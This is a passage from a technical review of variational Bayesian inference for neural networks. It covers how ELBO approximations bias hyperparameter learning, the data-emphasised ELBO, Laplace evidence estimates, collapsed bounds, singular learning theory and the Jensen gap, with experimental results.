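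Adding a low-rank term to the diagonal does not change the direction. The best covariance of this kind in their parameterisation matches the posterior exactly for $k$ of the weights and for how the other weights depend on them. Given those $k$ weights, $q$ is still diagonal over the others and still too wide at the training inputs.

A purely low-rank covariance replaces that remaining part with a tiny fixed constant. This removes most of the remaining uncertainty, so the variance at the training inputs is too small, and the updates raise $\sigma_f$ and lower $v$. Harvey and colleagues know of no one who uses this family in practice, but they suspect the same effect explains why sparse variational Gaussian processes, which restrict the posterior in a similar way, can overfit.

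The signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ then determines how closely the mean follows the data. Along an eigenvector of $XX^\top$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the updated mean leaves a fraction $1/(1 + \rho\lambda)$ of the outputs unexplained. The training error therefore falls as $\rho$ rises, moving the fit from underfitting toward overfitting. The proofs cover one round of updates from a common starting point. Even if that starting point is the optimum of the evidence, one round with a diagonal $q$ increases the training error.

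Harvey and colleagues drew 500 datasets of 20 points each from a Gaussian process with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01 to see where repeated updates lead. On each dataset, they fitted a regression on 1,024 random cosine functions of the input, starting from the true hyperparameters and running 1,000 rounds of updates. The diagonal and low-rank-plus-diagonal families underestimated the signal-to-noise ratio, and the low-rank family overestimated it. The errors shrank as the rank approached 1,024. In a plotted example with rank 512, the low-rank-plus-diagonal forecasts were still very uncertain near the training points, while the low-rank forecast followed them too closely.

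Learning the prior variance as well makes the diagonal case worse. The update sets the prior variance to the average, over the weights, of squared mean plus variance, and a diagonal $q$ underestimates those variances, which pushes the prior variance down. Learning the prior variance stopped the low-rank family from overfitting, but only by shrinking the prior variance to the tiny constant. Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior corrected the ratio at modest rank, but the right temperature depended on the family, and the data came from a process whose true ratio was known. With 100 features, the diagonal estimate moved steadily towards the true ratio as the number of data points grew to 10,000.

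### Isotropic posteriors and the data-emphasised ELBO

Networks usually have far more weights than training examples. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues tried to learn hyperparameters from the gradient of the ELBO and reported worse results, but gave no figures. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2026) explains the failure for an isotropic $q$, which has a separate mean for each weight but a single shared variance $\sigma_q^2$.

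Their first lemma concerns regression on random features with unit prior variance. Setting the derivative of the ELBO to zero gives

$$\sigma_q^2 = \frac{P}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)/v + P}.$$

The features are scaled so that $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)$ stays near $N\sigma_f^2$ regardless of the number of features. As $P$ grows with $N$ fixed, $\sigma_q^2$ therefore approaches the prior variance of 1. In the ten-observation example, the formula gives $P/(P+10)$, which matches the mean-field solution because all the weights in that example are alike.

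For networks, the prior can be a Gaussian with variance $\lambda$ centered on weights trained on another task. For fixed $q$, the best $\lambda$ is $\sigma_q^2$ plus the average squared distance of the means from the pre-trained weights. If the average movement per weight is small compared with $\sigma_q$, this choice gives a KL term of about $\delta^2/(2\sigma_q^2)$ nats, where $\delta$ is the Euclidean distance between the full vectors of means and pre-trained weights. With 1,000 images in ten classes, a perfect fit raises the log-likelihood by only 2,303 nats over uniform guessing. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.01, the KL term exceeds that gain once $\delta$ is more than about 0.68.

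Harvey, Petrov and Hughes trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier with more than a million weights, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Maximising the ELBO gave a test accuracy of 28.6%. During training the KL term shrank towards zero while the likelihood term did not visibly improve. Training with a different objective gave a $q$ with 87.3% accuracy, but the ordinary ELBO was higher for the $q$ with 28.6% across a range of prior variances, so the failure came from the objective rather than the optimiser.

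The different objective is the data-emphasised ELBO,

$$J(q, \eta) = \frac{P}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w, \eta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid \eta)\big),$$

which has the same maximum as an objective with a KL weight of $N/P$. In the regression model, the best variance is then $1/(1 + \sigma_f^2/v)$, which stays below the prior variance however many weights there are. This is the second lemma.

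The practical gain is a faster search. For a ResNet-50 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a grid of 36 regularisation settings and four learning rates took 88.5 hours. The data-emphasised ELBO learned the prior variances during training, so it needed only one run per learning rate, and the four runs took 2.2 hours in total. With a prior centred on the pre-trained weights, accuracy was 97.3% for the grid search and 96.8% for the data-emphasised ELBO. The method also reduced the calibration error on 1,000 images from 26.1% with the ordinary ELBO to 5.5%. Using only the mean weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging over ten draws from $q$, so these accuracies do not show that the spread of $q$ is useful.

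With this weight, $J$ is the ELBO for an enlarged dataset rather than the actual one, as when users count altered copies as new data. Rescaling it to the original data can give a value above the log evidence. Each example is counted $P/N$ times, which is more than a thousand for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. The factor also changes with the number of network weights, so comparing $J$ between architectures compares evidence for different datasets. Within one architecture the factor is constant, and Harvey, Petrov and Hughes use $J$ there to choose learning rates and prior variances. They found that when the factor is far above $P/N$, learning the regularisation strength fails much as it does when minimising the training loss alone, because the complexity penalty has too little influence.

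In the ten-observation example with 1,000 weights, maximising $J$ gives a signal variance of 0.030 and a noise variance of 0.930, while maximising the exact evidence gives 0.9 and 1. The fitted value is 0.970 with variance 0.029, while the exact values are 0.9 and 0.09. The fit is much better than with the ordinary ELBO, but the signal variance is not a usable estimate of the one that maximises the evidence, and the forecast is too confident. If the hyperparameters are fixed, $q$ does not narrow as data accumulate, which is also true with Huix and colleagues' weight. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes saw too little variance far from the data in their regression experiments.

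### Laplace estimates of the evidence

A Laplace approximation avoids the ELBO altogether. It finds a peak $w_*$ of the posterior by ordinary training, measures the curvature there and treats the posterior as a Gaussian:

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid w_*) + \log p(w_*) + \frac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log\det H,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(D, w)$ at $w_*$. The last three terms together act as the Occam factor. MacKay used this estimate for small networks in the early 1990s. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made it cheap enough to update during the training of modern networks, and found that models with a higher estimate tended to have higher test accuracy.

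The formula is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but a full matrix $H$ is too large for a big network. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) describes the usual substitutes, which are structured versions of the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix requires only first derivatives of the network's outputs. The substitutes that need the least computation keep only the diagonal. In linear regression, replacing $\det H$ with the product of its diagonal entries lowers the estimate by exactly the mean-field gap, so a diagonal Laplace estimate equals the best mean-field ELBO and has the same bias towards a weak signal.

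Harvey, Petrov and Hughes compared their method with a diagonal Laplace estimate that uses squared gradients instead of second derivatives. The table gives ResNet-50 test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training sets.

| Prior centred on | Method | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | Grid search | 69.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Pre-trained weights | Data-emphasised ELBO | 69.9% | 88.5% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
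| Pre-trained weights | Diagonal Laplace | 35.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 94.1% |
| Zero | Grid search | 67.7% | 87.7% | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| Zero | Data-emphasised ELBO | 62.3% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Zero | Diagonal Laplace | 67.5% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

Each method matched the grid search with one prior and did worse with the other. The Laplace estimate took about twice as long per run, but its total of 4.7 hours was also far below the grid search's 88.5 hours.

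A Laplace estimate also covers only one peak. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that observes $\sin(w)$ plus noise, where $w$ has a uniform prior between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Widening the prior adds new peaks at the same rate as it dilutes the old ones, so the true evidence hardly changes. The Laplace estimate falls because it includes only one peak but the whole width of the prior. They expect an ELBO with a single-peaked $q$ to have the same weakness, although the ELBO averages over a region instead of relying on the curvature at one point.

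### Collapsed bounds

Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), keep a valid lower bound and change the prior. In their simplest version, each weight has a Gaussian prior of variance $\gamma$ around its own unknown centre, and the centre has a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha$ around zero. For a given $q$ over the weights, the best distribution over the centres has a closed form. Substituting it into the ELBO removes the centres from the objective, which Tomczak and colleagues call collapsing the bound. Up to a constant, this leaves

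$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j \big(\sigma_j^2 + r\mu_j^2\big) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log \sigma_j^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log r, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \alpha}.$$

With $r = 1$ this is the ordinary ELBO. A smaller $r$ weakens the pull on the means but leaves the penalty on the variances unchanged. The last term is an Occam penalty on the extra freedom this gives the means, about 1.5 nats per weight at the suggested default of $r = 0.05$.

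The collapsed bound is tighter than the same bound with any other distribution over the centres. But averaging over the centres exactly would give each weight an ordinary Gaussian prior of variance $\gamma + \alpha$, and the ordinary ELBO for that prior is never lower than the collapsed one. The improvement in predictions therefore comes from the penalty, which constrains the means as a wide prior would and the variances as a narrow prior would, rather than from a smaller gap for that model.

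On MNIST, the collapsed bound reduced the test loss of a network with two hidden layers of 400 units from 0.094 to 0.047 nats per image, and its error from 2.42% to 1.34%. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network had an error of 13.3% with the collapsed bound, 22.9% with standard mean-field training and 15.3% with ordinary training. On STL-10, which has larger images and few labels, the collapsed bound reduced the mean-field error from 66.6% to 39.8%, but ordinary training reached 29.3%. In a small regression network, Tomczak and colleagues traced the gain to inactive units. The weaker pull lets their biases move to about −2, where a ReLU outputs zero for most inputs, so the units stop adding noise to the predictions.

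They also report that the bound can be used to choose $r$ without a validation set, because the bound rose as the test loss fell across several values of $r$. In that comparison they add an exponential prior on $r$ with parameter $5P$. If $5P$ is the rate, as the notation usually means, the prior and the Occam penalty together peak at $r = 0.1$ before any data enter. They recommend values between 0.01 and 0.1, so part of the agreement between the bound and the test loss may come from the prior.

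### When choosing by the ELBO is consistent

Blei and colleagues warned in a 2017 review of variational inference that "selecting based on a bound is not justified in theory". Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier justified this practice for mixture models in *Consistency of Variational Bayes Inference for Estimation and Model Selection in Mixtures* (2018). Chérief-Abdellatif extended the justification to any countable set of models for independent, identically distributed data in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (2018).

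His criterion gives each model $K$ a prior probability $\pi_K$ and selects the one with the highest value of $\mathrm{ELBO}(K) - \log(1/\pi_K)$. The likelihood in this ELBO carries a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that a true model $K_0$ exists and that its approximating family contains some $q$ satisfying two conditions: its average KL divergence from the true data distribution is at most $r_N$ nats per observation, and its KL divergence from the prior is at most $N r_N$. The expected error of the selected approximation is then at most

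$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{1 - \alpha}\, r_N + \frac{\log(1/\pi_{K_0})}{N(1 - \alpha)}.$$

The error is a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence, between the true distribution of the data and the one that a draw from $q$ implies. If $r_N$ goes to zero as data accumulate, so does the error. When none of the models is true, a similar bound holds with an extra term for the distance between the true distribution and the best available model.

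The guarantee covers the estimated distribution, so the selected model can differ from the true one as long as it predicts about as well. Its bound becomes infinite at $\alpha = 1$, so it does not cover the ordinary ELBO. It also does not cover the data-emphasised ELBO, which gives the data more weight than the ordinary ELBO does, because the guarantee requires giving them less.

The conditions are hard to meet for very wide networks. In the earlier linear network with 1,000 hidden units and ten observations, a mean-field $q$ with the right predictive mean has a KL divergence of at least 28.7 nats from the prior. Using this $q$ would require $r_N$ to be at least 2.87. If the true $f$ is 1, always predicting zero has an error of only 0.5 nats per observation, so the theorem's guarantee is not useful here. The theorem is informative when the dataset grows while the models stay the same size,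 which is also where Harvey and colleagues saw the bias disappear.

*Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) proves that, for a large dataset of $N$ points, the mean-field ELBO stays within a constant of −1/2 times the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with $d$ parameters, that quantity is the maximum log-likelihood minus $\frac{d}{2}\log N$. Maximising the ELBO therefore selects the same model as the BIC whenever the best model's BIC is better than every other model's by at least order $\log N$.

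A bounded difference is plausible if the data eventually determine every parameter. In the regression with two weights and a single repeated input, the data never determine both weights, and the gap grows by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Networks with redundant weights have many directions in weight space that the data don't determine.

### Whether the evidence itself chooses well

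Even if the bound equaled the evidence, choosing models by it could still favor one that predicts less well, according to Lotfi and colleagues. The evidence measures how probable the data are under the prior, whereas most users want to know how well the trained model will predict. The two can differ because the log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each data point given the earlier ones, and the early predictions, made from almost no data, count as much as the late ones.

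In the ten-observation example, raising the signal variance from 100 to 10,000 changes the fitted value only from 0.999 to 1.000, but lowers the log evidence from −17.15 to −19.45, below the −18.69 of the model that always predicts zero. Choosing by evidence would therefore favor a model that cannot learn over one whose forecasts are almost the best possible.

Lotfi and colleagues compare two models built from sine and cosine waves. The larger has waves up to order 9, like the process that generated the data, and the smaller stops at order 3. On 100 points, the log evidence is 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, although the larger model predicts new points better once it has seen about 50. The smaller model has the higher evidence until there are 297 points. The larger model's prior assigns high probability to strong high-order waves, which the true process rarely has. With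 a prior that matches the process, the larger model predicts well at both small and large sample sizes.

They also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the prior was narrow, networks with a higher evidence estimate tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative, even though the prior's width hardly affected accuracy. The evidence values are Laplace estimates, so the negative correlation could come from a flaw in the evidence itself or in the estimate. The wave example avoids this ambiguity because its evidence is exact.

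Choosing hyperparameters by the evidence can also lead to overfitting. If the search includes a prior concentrated on a single overfitted solution, that prior has high evidence. It also has a high ELBO, because $q$ can equal the prior. Learning the centres of the priors, as Tomczak and colleagues do, increases this risk, which is why their penalty on small values of $r$ matters.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms of the sum, which leaves the log probability of the later data given the earlier data. This conditional marginal likelihood reverses the ranking in the wave example. It also correlates with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, except for large convolutional networks with poorly calibrated confidence.

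Defenders of the evidence can attribute its poor correlation with accuracy to the choice of prior. When Lotfi and colleagues tuned the prior width by the Laplace estimate, as Immer and colleagues recommend, the correlation across all 25 networks became positive again. The correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks when one width was used for the whole network, and a separate width for each layer worked better. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews the dispute and judges the marginal likelihood a reasonable approach to model selection.

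*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post written in response, agrees that the evidence is rarely the right criterion for selecting a model, but questions replacing it with the conditional version. It argues that the conditional version is close to cross-validation, and that scoring held-out points one by one is often more reliable when the aim is good predictions. In a toy linear regression, every criterion it examines can fail to predict performance on new data.

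A mean-field ELBO doesn't correct the evidence's bias towards underfitting, because its gap also favours underfitting. At a signal variance of 100, the regression's exact log evidence is −17.15, which is still higher than that of the model that always predicts zero, but the best mean-field ELBO with 1,000 weights is −360.

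## Whether a higher bound means better predictions

When the model is fixed, a higher ELBO means that $q$ is closer to the exact posterior. Predictions improve only if they also move closer to the exact posterior's predictions and those predictions are good. A small gap does not guarantee accurate predictions even when the model is correct, and when the model is misspecified, the exact posterior itself may predict badly.

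### The gap and predictive error in singular models

*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) uses singular learning theory to examine how the gap relates to predictive error. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which many weight settings give the same function. A model is regular if every weight setting gives a different distribution over outputs and any small change in the weights alters that distribution to first order. Neural networks are singular because they break these conditions. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged.

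One of Wei and Lau's examples is the network $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, whose two weights are uniform between 0 and 1 under the prior. If the true function is zero, every setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is correct, so the correct settings form two edges of a square. Settings with $ab$ below 0.01 cover 5.6% of the square, and those with $ab$ below 0.001 cover 0.8%. Making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts the share by a factor of seven, whereas around a single correct point in two dimensions the factor would be a hundred.

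The prior probability of weights whose average KL divergence from the truth is below $\epsilon$ falls roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, where the coefficient $\lambda$ is called the real log canonical threshold. A regular model with $P$ weights has $\lambda = P/2$, and a singular one can have a much smaller value. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ is 1/2, while a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 1$.

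Let $S_N$ be the average negative log probability of the $N$ training outputs under the true distribution, and let $q^*$ be the best member of the approximating family. Wei and Lau compare three quantities for large $N$, averaged over datasets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
-\log p(D) &\approx N S_N + \lambda \log N, \\
-\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*) &\approx N S_N + \lambda_{\text{bound}} \log N, \\
\text{predictive error of } q^* &\approx \lambda_{\text{pred}} / N.
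\end{aligned}
$$

The term $N S_N$ comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if the true distribution were known. The coefficient $\lambda$ determines how much not knowing the weights adds to the negative log evidence, and $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ determines how much it adds to the negative evidence lower bound, where $q^*$ replaces the posterior. Since $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ is never below $\lambda$, the gap is about $(\lambda_{\text{bound}} - \lambda)\log N$. The coefficient $\lambda_{\text{pred}}$ determines the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of new outputs. Researchers have derived $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pred}}$ only for particular models, such as linear networks, and not for neural networks in general.

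For the exact posterior, the same coefficient $\lambda$ determines both the evidence and the predictive error. The log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities of successive outputs, so the expected error on output $N+1$ is the increase in the $\lambda\log N$ term in the negative log evidence, $\lambda\log(N+1) - \lambda\log N$, which is about $\lambda/N$. This doesn't hold for the ELBO, because training refits $q$ after a new observation, and the change in the ELBO is generally not the log probability that the old $q$ gave to that observation. So $\lambda_{\text{pred}}$ can be larger or smaller than $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$.

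Wei and Lau call a case favourable if $\lambda_{\text{pred}}$ is below $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$, because a good bound then limits the predictive error. In unfavourable cases, the bound can be nearly tight while the predictive error is large. They cite Nakajima and Watanabe's analysis of linear networks, where both cases occur, depending on the true function and the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units. Wei and Lau go further, writing that the predictive error may be arbitrarily high when the bound is close to optimal. They support this with the lack of a general relation between the coefficients, not with an extreme example.

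The difference in scale between log evidence and predictive error makes this plausible. One of their test models is a tanh network with 560 weights and a true function of zero, for which $\lambda$ is 8.36 instead of the regular value of 280. With 5,012 observations, not knowing the weights lowers the log evidence by about 71 nats, while the exact posterior's expected predictive error is only 0.0017 nats. A gap of 1 nat would be small compared with 71, but it is about 600 times the predictive error, so an approximation with that gap could predict much worse than the exact posterior.

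If $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ exceeds $\lambda$, the gap grows without limit as data accumulate, but the predictive error still falls to zero. A $q$ can also miss much of the posterior without adding much to the gap. In the two-weight example, a mean-field $q$ can leave $a$ spread between 0 and 1 and keep $b$ within about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of zero. This $q$ covers only one of the two edges, but the other edge represents the same zero function. The KL divergence of $q$ from the prior is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log N$, so $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ equals $\lambda$.

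### Rankings by bound and by prediction

Wei and Lau used normalising flows to test whether a higher ELBO means better predictions. A flow draws from a simple base distribution and passes the draw through an invertible network trained to maximise the ELBO. The base is usually a Gaussian, but they also tried a generalised gamma distribution. In singular learning theory, a suitable change of coordinates turns the posterior into a mixture of simple non-Gaussian forms, and the generalised gamma has such a form. They prove that, under a condition on the model, the right change of coordinates would keep a simplified version of the gap from growing with $N$. Nobody can compute this change for a realistic network, so the flow has to learn an approximation to it.

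The experiments used linear, ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer and 14 to 560 weights. Wei and Lau generated the data from the same networks, which rules out misspecification. They used ten dataset sizes from 1,000 to 5,012, drew 30 datasets of each size, and trained flows of four sizes with each base. They measured predictive error on 10,000 new observations.

With the smaller flows, the gamma base gave a clearly higher ELBO for the linear and ReLU networks at every width. The predictions followed the same ranking in the linear networks, but in the ReLU networks the gamma base did not always predict better. For a tanh network with 115 hidden units and the smallest flow, the Gaussian base had the higher ELBO but also the higher predictive error.

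These reversals show that test log-likelihood and the ELBO can rank approximating families differently. However, the networks are very small, and each result depends on how well the optimiser performed. Wei and Lau note that some of the smaller Gaussian flows were such poor approximations that the predicted $1/N$ decline in error fitted them badly.

### The Jensen gap for one observation

The formula $\lambda/N$ for the exact posterior's predictive error assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true process. Without that assumption, even a gap of zero does not make the forecasts good, because the ELBO and the predictive score treat the spread of $q$ differently. The ELBO averages the log-likelihood of each observation over $q$, whereas the log score of a forecast takes the logarithm after averaging. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

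$$J_n = \log \mathbb{E}_q[p(y_n \mid x_n, w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)] \ge 0.$$

This Jensen gap is zero only if all networks drawn from $q$ give the observation the same probability. It is separate from the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence, and is usually positive even when $q$ is the exact posterior.

For a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $v$, let $r$ be the difference between the output and the mean forecast, and let $u$ be the variance of $f$ under $q$. The two terms are then

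$$\log \mathbb{E}_q[p] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi(v+u) - \frac{r^2}{2(v+u)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi v - \frac{r^2 + u}{2v}.$$

Suppose the assumed noise variance is 1 and a typical residual is 3. Raising $u$ from 0 to 8 gives the forecast a variance of 9, which matches the squared residual, and improves the log score by 2.9 nats. The same change lowers the expected log-likelihood by 4 nats, so maximising the ELBO favours the overconfident forecast.

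In such a case, a worse approximation can predict better. Suppose the noise variance in the regression with ten observations and 1,000 weights is 2 instead of the assumed 1. The exact posterior's forecast of a new output at the training input has a variance of 1.09, which is too small, while the mean-field forecast has a variance of 1.99. If the fitted mean is right, the mean-field forecast's expected log score is 0.11 nats higher, even though its evidence lower bound is 3.78 nats below the log evidence.

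More data do not guarantee the best predictions. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains that under standard conditions, as the data grow, the exact and variational posteriors both concentrate on the single setting of the weights closest to the truth. He proves that this setting gives the best predictions if and only if no weighted average of the model's distributions is closer to the truth. A correct model always meets this condition because its best setting matches the truth exactly. A misspecified model can meet it too, but often an average is closer.

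Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, give an extreme example. Their model is a Gaussian with unknown mean and a fixed variance of 1, while the true distribution is a mixture of two wider Gaussians whose centres are 8 apart. With five observations, the exact posterior's predictive distribution is 6.7 nats from the truth in KL divergence. With infinite data it is 6.9 nats away, because the posterior concentrates on a single mean between the two peaks. A two-peaked distribution over the mean could reproduce the truth exactly.

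### Putting the average inside the logarithm

Morningstar and colleagues change the training objective so that it rewards good averages. For each observation, they draw $m$ sets of weights and take the logarithm of the average likelihood:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w_1,\dots,w_m \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(y_n \mid x_n, w_j)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

This objective equals the ELBO when $m = 1$, and increasing $m$ removes more of the Jensen gap. Implementing it in existing code can take a single-line change. Unlike the importance-weighted bound, it averages the likelihood of each observation separately and can exceed the log evidence. In the earlier model with a two-valued weight, the objective is −0.578 at the exact posterior for large $m$, while the log evidence is −0.693. Its justification is a bound on the error for new data rather than a bound on the log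 evidence.

In the example with two peaks, when there were five observations, the new objective with large $m$ reduced the distance to the truth from 6.7 to 0.26 nats. Morningstar and colleagues then trained small Bayesian networks on 10,000 points from each of three processes that their fixed-noise Gaussian likelihood could not represent. They also tested an objective by Masegosa, which subtracts from the expected loss a term that measures how much the sampled networks disagree about each observation. The table gives the KL divergence between the true and learned predictive distributions.

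| True process | ELBO | Masegosa's objective | Average inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise than the model assumes | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Outputs on two separate branches | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

Replacing the Gaussian $q$ with a richer family, a mixture of Gaussians, barely changed the ELBO's result on the two-branch data, from 14.21 to 14.19. But when Morningstar and colleagues gave the model a better likelihood, with two components, all three objectives performed well. The large differences in the table therefore reflect how wrong the original likelihood was, and a user who can correct it may not need a new objective.

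The improvement also depends on the task. Masegosa tested his objectives on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifying images and predicting the lower half of an image from the upper half. His objectives improved on standard variational training except in CIFAR-10 classification, where none of the variational methods beat a single network trained with the prior as a penalty. He suspects the cause is a poor prior or an overly simple $q$.

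This kind of misspecification is less likely in classification. Averaging several lists of class probabilities gives another list of class probabilities, which a flexible enough network could produce with a single setting of the weights. Morningstar and colleagues describe their image classifiers as mostly well specified, but their objective still gave better predictions for the same KL divergence from the prior. In their image-completion experiments, the benefit levelled off or reversed when $m$ became large, which they suggest may be due to noisier gradients.

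### Why a Bayesian last layer ignores the residuals

Procházka calculates what the Jensen gap costs when only the last layer of a network is Bayesian. The lower layers have ordinary weights and turn each input into a vector of $H$ features, $\psi_n$. The output is $f_n = w^\top\psi_n$, and $q$ is a Gaussian over $w$ with a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Adding and subtracting the log score of each observation gives an exact decomposition:

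$$-\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_q[p(y_n \mid f_n)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n.$$

The first sum is the loss of the actual forecasts on the training data. Procházka calls the last sum the binding because it ties $q$ to the posterior. Without it, training would fit the forecasts directly to the data, with the KL term as a penalty.

The binding cancels the part of the loss that responds to the size of the residuals. Write $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of one observation and $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for its derivatives with respect to $f$. Starting from a forecast with no uncertainty in $f$, a small increase in the variance of $f$ changes the loss and the Jensen gap at the rates

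$$\text{loss of the forecast: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell'' + \ell'^2), \qquad \text{Jensen gap: } \tfrac{1}{2}\ell'^2, \qquad \text{sum: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\ell''.$$

For a count with a Poisson likelihood and predicted mean $\mu = e^f$, $\ell'$ is the residual $y - \mu$ and $\ell''$ is $-\mu$. More variance in $f$ therefore improves the forecast if the squared residual exceeds $\mu$. The ELBO's data term does not contain the squared residual, so more variance increases the loss at the rate $\mu/2$ however large the residual is.

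At the optimum of the ELBO, with a prior variance of $s^2$, the covariance satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{s^2} I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n \psi_n\psi_n^\top,$$

where $h_n$ is $1/v$ for Gaussian noise and the average predicted rate for Poisson counts. For a fixed mean forecast and noise variance, the observed outputs do not appear. The variance of $f$ depends only on where the inputs lie, and it shrinks as data accumulate. With Gaussian noise, its average over the training inputs is at most $vH/N$. A last layer with 50 features and 10,000 observations can therefore widen its forecasts by at most 0.5% of the noise variance on average, however badly the noise model fits.

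This is a property of the exact posterior as well as of the approximation, and with Gaussian noise the two coincide.

### The cost for different likelihoods

With a Gaussian likelihood, training can raise the noise variance $v$ to the average size of the squared residuals. The remaining cost arises because $v$ is the same for every input. If the true variance around the mean forecast is $V(x)$ and the covariance can represent its shape, the cost for large datasets is

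$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log \mathbb{E}[V(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log V(x)]\big)$$

nats per observation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half, this is 0.26 nats. It is zero if the noise is the same everywhere.

A Poisson likelihood has no noise parameter, because its variance always equals its mean. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this. A posterior over the last layer cannot supply the missing variance, so the model is fully penalized for forecasts that are too narrow.

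Procházka froze the features and the mean forecast of trained networks and refitted the covariance in two ways, once to optimize the predictive score and once as the posterior or the ELBO requires. Across eight standard regression datasets, using the posterior's covariance worsened the score by a median of 0.23 nats per observation, with a range from 0.01 to 1.15. On synthetic data with uneven noise, the difference increased from 0.21 to 8.5 nats when Procházka prevented the noise variance from rising. This supports the explanation that the noise variance normally rises and offsets most of the harm from using the posterior's covariance.

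The next table gives the corresponding loss for four sets of counts, along with the test loss of three complete models in nats per observation. The negative binomial likelihood is similar to the Poisson but has a dispersion parameter that allows extra variance. Here the negative binomial model uses one dispersion value for all inputs, and neither it nor the plain Poisson model has a distribution over weights.

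| Counts | Cost of the ELBO's covariance | Loss: plain Poisson | Loss: negative binomial | Loss: Poisson, $q$ trained for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 2.40 | 10.05 | 4.92 | 4.88 |
| Weekly influenza cases | 9.76 | 121.88 | 8.51 | 8.64 |
| Shares of news articles | 48.2 | 2,836 | 9.02 | 8.75 |
| Growth rings of abalone | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Using a posterior covariance changed predictions by at most 0.01 nats on datasets that the Poisson model fits well, such as the abalone counts, which have almost no overdispersion. On the bicycle data and two synthetic datasets, it worsened predictions by 2 to 9 nats with a Poisson likelihood but by only 0.01 to 0.05 nats with a negative binomial one. On the influenza data, the negative binomial model predicted better than a model trained directly for prediction. Procházka therefore recommends changing the likelihood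 first.

Early stopping kept $q$ away from its optimum, so networks trained on the ELBO in the usual way lost less than the controlled comparison implies, at most 2.1 nats when the data were split at random. With longer training, their forecasts moved towards those of the plain Poisson model. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same features also produced forecasts like that model's. On the two overdispersed synthetic datasets it was 12 and 5 nats worse than direct training, and on synthetic data from a true Poisson process it did equally well. A more accurate posterior therefore made these forecasts worse, so a poor approximation cannot explain the loss.

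A user can estimate the loss in predictive accuracy from an ordinary network, without fitting a distribution over weights. Procházka's test trains a Poisson network on each half of the training data and applies it to the other half. It then averages the squared residuals divided by the predicted means, which gives about 1 if the Poisson model is right. The test predicts a loss when this average is at least 1.35 and the excess is statistically significant. Of 28 further sets of counts, 25 had both a prediction from the test and a usable outcome, and the test was right on 24 of these. Always predicting a loss would have been right on 18. Procházka fixed the main rules in advance but changed some after a pilot, and describes the validation as exploratory.

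These results concern the last layer. A smaller set of experiments also used distributions over the weights of lower layers. On synthetic overdispersed counts, direct training came within 0.07 nats of the best possible loss. Training with the ELBO gave a loss 0.1 to 0.4 nats above the best possible with early stopping, and 2.8 to 10 nats above it after full training. These figures are less certain because uncertainty was passed through the layers approximately.

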